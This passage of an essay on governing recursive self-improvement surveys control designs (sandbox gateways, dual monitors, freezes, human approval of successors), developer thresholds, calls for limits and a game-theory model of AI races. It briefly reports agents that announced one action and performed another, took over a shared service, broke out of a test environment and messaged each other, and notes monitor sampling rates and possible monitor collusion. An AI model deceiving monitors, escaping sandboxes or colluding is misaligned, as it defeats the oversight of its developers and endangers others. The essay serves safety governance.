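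The airline could also judge the process that edits the agent instead of judging each version. If the process's gate has let through 300 edits and later reviews found none of them harmful, the same arithmetic puts the rate of harmful edits below 1%. At one edit a day, that still allows three or four harmful edits a year, each of which could affect thousands of bookings. The record would also stop applying if the supplier changed the gate.

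An agent could also keep its autonomy for actions that an edit doesn't concern. For example, a new line about greetings wouldn't affect its permission to issue refunds. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues count against this, because lessons from harmless tasks also changed how agents handled harmful ones. Gong and colleagues recommend reassessing the risks after lasting updates and keeping the power to approve an update separate from the power to propose it. They add that a different verifier isn't necessarily independent.

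Replay combined with monthly releases seems the most practical of these answers, at least for edits to instructions. It would also leave people fewer decisions to make, although their work may not shrink as much as operators hope. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes a group of agents that develop software and improve their own written rules from one project to the next, with people approving the changes. Each change has a recorded author, reason and approver, and a rule's entry also records any failure to prevent the problem it was meant to solve. Some gates failed without any visible error, often because an input contained more than one item, stray spaces or another operating system's line endings. The human work of running the process did not decrease by itself. The paper recommends that operators track this work explicitly and have each verifier tested by someone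 other than its author.

### A design for AI that builds AI

Earned autonomy is of little use when AI does the research that produces its successor, because a newly trained model has no track record. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) describe a design for this situation in *How to govern self-improving AI*, published in full by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They argue that safety rules in nuclear power, aviation and finance assume that people can understand the work, that they can keep up with its pace and that someone can answer for it, but recursive self-improvement undermines all three assumptions.

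In this design, the research model works in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only way out is a gateway that every action must pass through. The gateway is ordinary software, not an AI model. It performs only operations that people have approved in advance, records each one, and can stop the model at any moment. The model therefore can't announce one action and carry out another, as some of OpenAI's agents learned to do in July 2026. But those agents also took over a shared service, so a single gateway would be an obvious target, and the rest of the design depends on keeping it secure.

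Before a project begins, human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers. Routine work goes ahead without delay. Actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing how the company will train or evaluate its next model, need a written case and human approval. This saves a great deal of reviewing, but it relies on people to foresee which actions matter. When OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages, for example, a single message could easily have looked routine.

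A monitoring model from the same company checks every action before it happens. Ginns and colleagues think that only a model with similar abilities could check everything, but such a model may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. They therefore add a second monitor from a different AI company, which must approve every non-routine action and checks a sample of the routine ones. If it checks 5% of the routine actions, it has a 5% chance of seeing a harmful plan that takes one action, and a 64% chance of seeing at least one step of a plan that takes 20. The monitor may not recognise that step as part of a plan.

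Companies will probably resist this part of the design most, because a competitor's model would read their most important research decisions. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to avoid helping competitors. Ginns and colleagues assume that the company would agree or that a law would require it to. A company might accept this more readily if the competitor's model ran on a closed system that could send nothing back to the competitor.

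The second monitor reports to an external review panel rather than the developer. The panel answers to a government body and can raise concerns with it without involving the company's board. The gateway also logs every action in a record that reveals any tampering, with a copy kept outside the company, so the panel wouldn't have to rely on the company for evidence.

Each monitoring system can freeze a run on its own, so runs can be stopped almost instantly. Only a human member of the external panel can lift the freeze. If a monitor had frozen OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in, the company would have had to persuade a panel member to restart them. The drawback is regular false alarms. If a model takes 100,000 actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 50,000, the panel has two freezes a day to examine, possibly in the middle of the night. Its members could tire of these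 reviews, just as programmers tire of permission requests.

A person also has to approve the creation or promotion of every successor model. This puts a check between generations, but Conitzer's worry that such approval could become a formality applies here too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that when people direct large numbers of agents and look only at exceptions, nobody verifies that those people understand the work, and proposes auditing their understanding. For example, an auditor might ask the person who approved a successor to explain, without AI help, how it differs from the current model and which evidence shows that it is safe.

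Ginns and colleagues add further layers to these parts, including a supervisory monitor, an internal audit system, a team to review escalated cases, external auditors and whistleblowing procedures. They believe theirs is the first practical attempt at a complete system of this kind.

### Five incidents on paper

They tested the design against five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems have done in real experiments. By their assessment, it would stop three before they took effect. The preventive controls would not be enough in the other two, where the outcome would depend on how quickly the monitors or the panel noticed.

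In a test like this, someone describes what the AI system does, works out which component would notice and traces the consequences. This can reveal a missing component with little effort, before anyone builds anything, and the two failures suggest that Ginns and colleagues didn't choose only easy cases. But the same people designed the system, selected the incidents and judged how each component would respond. The incidents also aren't a representative sample of what could go wrong, so three out of five can't be read as a 60% success rate.

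The Hugging Face break-in shows how easily testing a design only on paper can mislead. On paper, this design prevents the attack, because a gateway that performs only approved operations would have blocked the agents' route to the internet. But OpenAI's own test environment was also meant to be closed, and a gateway could have unknown flaws too. Building a small version and paying people, or setting AI models, to get harmful actions past it would be more informative. The designers could then measure how many of those actions each component caught, as researchers have done with human supervisors.

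### When to start taking precautions

A company that adopted such controls would also need to know when to turn them on. AI developers have tried to decide this in advance by setting thresholds, which are levels of ability or speed at which they promise to take extra precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were inadequate.

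Developers' thresholds for self-improvement differ a good deal. One of Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reached the "high" level if it helped every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, relative to 2024. The "critical" level was fully automated AI research, which could be indicated by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one level for AI that substantially accelerated progress beyond the historical rate, and another for AI that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

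A model that doubled the pace of progress would therefore have reached Anthropic's threshold and arguably one of Google DeepMind's, but would be well short of OpenAI's fivefold measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about double, so the difference already matters. Common standards could make these thresholds comparable, and OpenAI proposed international standards in September 2026.

Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework, and three new versions took effect in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each version so readers can see what changed. It also prohibits retaliation against staff who report breaches. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but a company that revises its policy as it approaches a threshold will find it hard to show that convenience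 didn't influence the change.

An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu objects to the whole approach. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), the proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic start from a model's abilities and the risk of catastrophe, and don't break the loop of self-improvement into parts that someone could control separately. The article proposes five tiers instead:

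| How much the AI does | What the article would require |
|---|---|
| Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| Proposing its own hypotheses and changing its structure | Limits on resources and compulsory external tests |
| Most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audit |
| The complete loop | No unsupervised development, with the strictest safeguards and joint international assessment for any experiment |

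Four gates accompany the tiers. They govern what the AI may modify, which important resources it can use, whether one system can both make and evaluate a change, and whether a major change can go live without human approval. Companies would also have to carry liability insurance to match their tier. The tiers are easier to check than a rate of progress, because an inspector can see whether the same AI system both wrote and approved a change. A company might move between tiers several times in one project.

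The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, began its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* with a grant of $875,000. The project starts from the observation that people broadly agree on the risk but not on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. The institute expects recursive self-improvement to emerge through many compounding improvements rather than a single breakthrough. The project's first article, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

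The institute's definition of recursive self-improvement, like Conitzer's, requires an improved AI system to make further improvements. A tool that speeds up a company's tests would not count unless it led to a better model that then improved the next one. Ginns and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as an AI system proposing, carrying out, evaluating and integrating changes without human involvement. If a company's staff approved every step but no longer understood any of them, the company could already be engaged in recursive self-improvement under the institute's definition, but not under the narrower one. A regulator who adopted the narrower definition would therefore give companies a reason to keep people in the process only to approve changes as a formality.

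Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers in a study cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers were sceptical about defining effective red lines for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people worry about. This scepticism is a good reason not to rely on one threshold, but a weaker argument against simple rules such as human approval of each successor, which can be useful even if they don't match the danger exactly.

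### Calls for limits

Others want governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) now instead of working out how to manage it. On 24 September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society published the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), which urges countries to limit RSI and argues that governments must act quickly to prevent major crises. In the same month, a group of national leaders issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, by calling for immediate limits on companies' use of RSI.

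The Future of Life Institute sharpened its criticism in November with *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published the week Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

The British government has so far favoured an international agreement on human control of AI, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate one, called the "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

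The best argument for a limit is that nobody has shown that the alternatives work. The most detailed design for governing self-improving AI has passed three of five tests on paper. A company can wait for better evidence and still start later, but it may not be able to undo starting too early. Ginns and colleagues reply that a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agrees to it and someone can verify their compliance. They don't expect such an agreement, so they want governments to prepare for self-improvement.

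The two positions overlap, because an external panel that can keep a research run frozen is a limit on recursive self-improvement, and enforcing any limit would require records and inspectors. They disagree mainly over whether companies may proceed while governments build these institutions.

Conitzer describes how hard it is even to agree on when recursive self-improvement would make sense. At an October 2026 meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, a working group tried to list the conditions. One person declined to take part because no reasonable list seemed possible. The others listed their conditions in a spreadsheet. Some wanted companies to fix weaknesses in computer security first, and others wanted a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One person wanted assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space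 probes.

Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were picturing different outcomes. If the process doesn't fizzle out, it might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mostly through computers, AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow, or AI whose reasoning people can't understand at all. Human approval of each successor could work well in the first case, but in the last it would be meaningless, like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

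Some researchers hope to have AI do alignment research. Conitzer sees a contradiction in automating it completely, because building the AI that does this research would be the last alignment work people do. They would have to get it right without understanding what might follow.

### Doubts about the concept

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls recursive self-improvement a speculative concept and asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Salvaggio also connects talk of an intelligence explosion with a financial boom, noting that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when METR's estimate appeared.

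Asking what the "self" in "self-improving" refers to helps establish who is accountable. When Anthropic trains a new model, it uses staff, computing power and existing models, and the old model doesn't change. If the company is what improves, the company has to explain the improvement and can't leave that to a model that supposedly improved itself.

The commercial motive is a good reason to be careful with a company's claims, but it doesn't account for the acceleration that METR measured. The controls are needed whether or not "self-improvement" is the right description. An airline needs to know which edits its agent has kept, and the public needs to know what a new model can do.

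### Why one company may start if another might

People who favour limits often describe the problem as a race that nobody wants to run. Conitzer uses game theory to examine when that is true. Two parties, A and B, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1, but each process causes expected damage of r to both parties. If the damage from two processes adds up, A's results are as follows, and B's are symmetrical.

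| | B starts | B doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| A doesn't start | −r | 0 |

A is better off by 1 − r if it starts, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both parties will therefore start whenever r is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is less than the 0 each would get if neither started once r is above ½. When r is ¾, for example, each loses ½. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. When r is ¼, both gain by starting. When r is 1½, even a party that cares only about itself loses by starting, so neither should start.

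Now suppose a second process adds no danger, perhaps because recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. If both start, each then gets 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. If r is 1½, A should hold back as long as B does, because starting alone would lower its payoff from 0 to −½. But if B has already started, A should start too, because it loses 1½ by holding back and only ½ by starting. This game, which game theorists call a Stag Hunt, has two stable outcomes, one in which neither starts and one in which both do.

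Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one neighbour's candle is enough to burn it down, so a neighbour gains nothing by going without candles if the other already lights them. Yet it would be crazy for both to light candles when they could agree not to. Conitzer suggests that they might do so out of habit, because they used to burn tiny candles that gave off little heat and kept lighting candles when only very large ones were available. AI companies may likewise expect each other to press ahead because they always have.

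The difference between the two games matters for policy. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise not to start is unreliable without enforcement, since each party gains by breaking it. In a Stag Hunt, each party wants to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too, so reliable inspection might be enough. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between adding up fully and not at all. Outside records and monitors would then be useful both for catching misbehaving models and for showing one company or country that another had not started.

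The model is deliberately simple, with two identical parties that decide once and agree on the risk. Disagreement about the risk makes coordination much harder, because one optimist is enough to make both parties start. Suppose the damage isn't additive, and A puts r at ¾ while B puts it at 1½. A will start whatever B does. B would prefer that nobody started, but once A has started, B's best choice is to start as well. Real companies can also start gradually, without a single clear decision, though Conitzer notes that a well-defined red line would create one.

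Conitzer concludes that people don't yet understand the risks of recursive self-improvement well enough to assert that it is safe, and that clarity about how to think about those risks should come first. This supports the case for waiting, but a company that estimates the risk as low won't feel bound by it.

The table sets out the main components of these proposals and where each appears.

| Component | Where it appears |
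|---|---|
| Graded permission | Zheng and colleagues (levels for an application), Ginns and colleagues (tiers of actions), Huxiu (tiers of self-improvement) |
| Thresholds for extra precautions | Policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Approval separate from proposal | Gong and colleagues, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Ginns and colleagues, Huxiu |
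| Human approval of major changes | *From Software Factory to Solution Factory*, Ginns and colleagues, Huxiu |
| Record that is hard to alter | Ginns and colleagues, Huxiu |
| Independent outside checks | Ginns and colleagues, Huxiu, Manchester Compact |
| Restart only with an outsider's consent | Ginns and colleagues |
| Disclosure of risks or incidents | Huxiu, Manchester Compact |
| Responsibility settled in advance | Zheng and colleagues, Huxiu (with insurance) |
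| Limits on recursive self-improvement itself | AI Safety Connect, Brakel, Huxiu (for the complete loop) |
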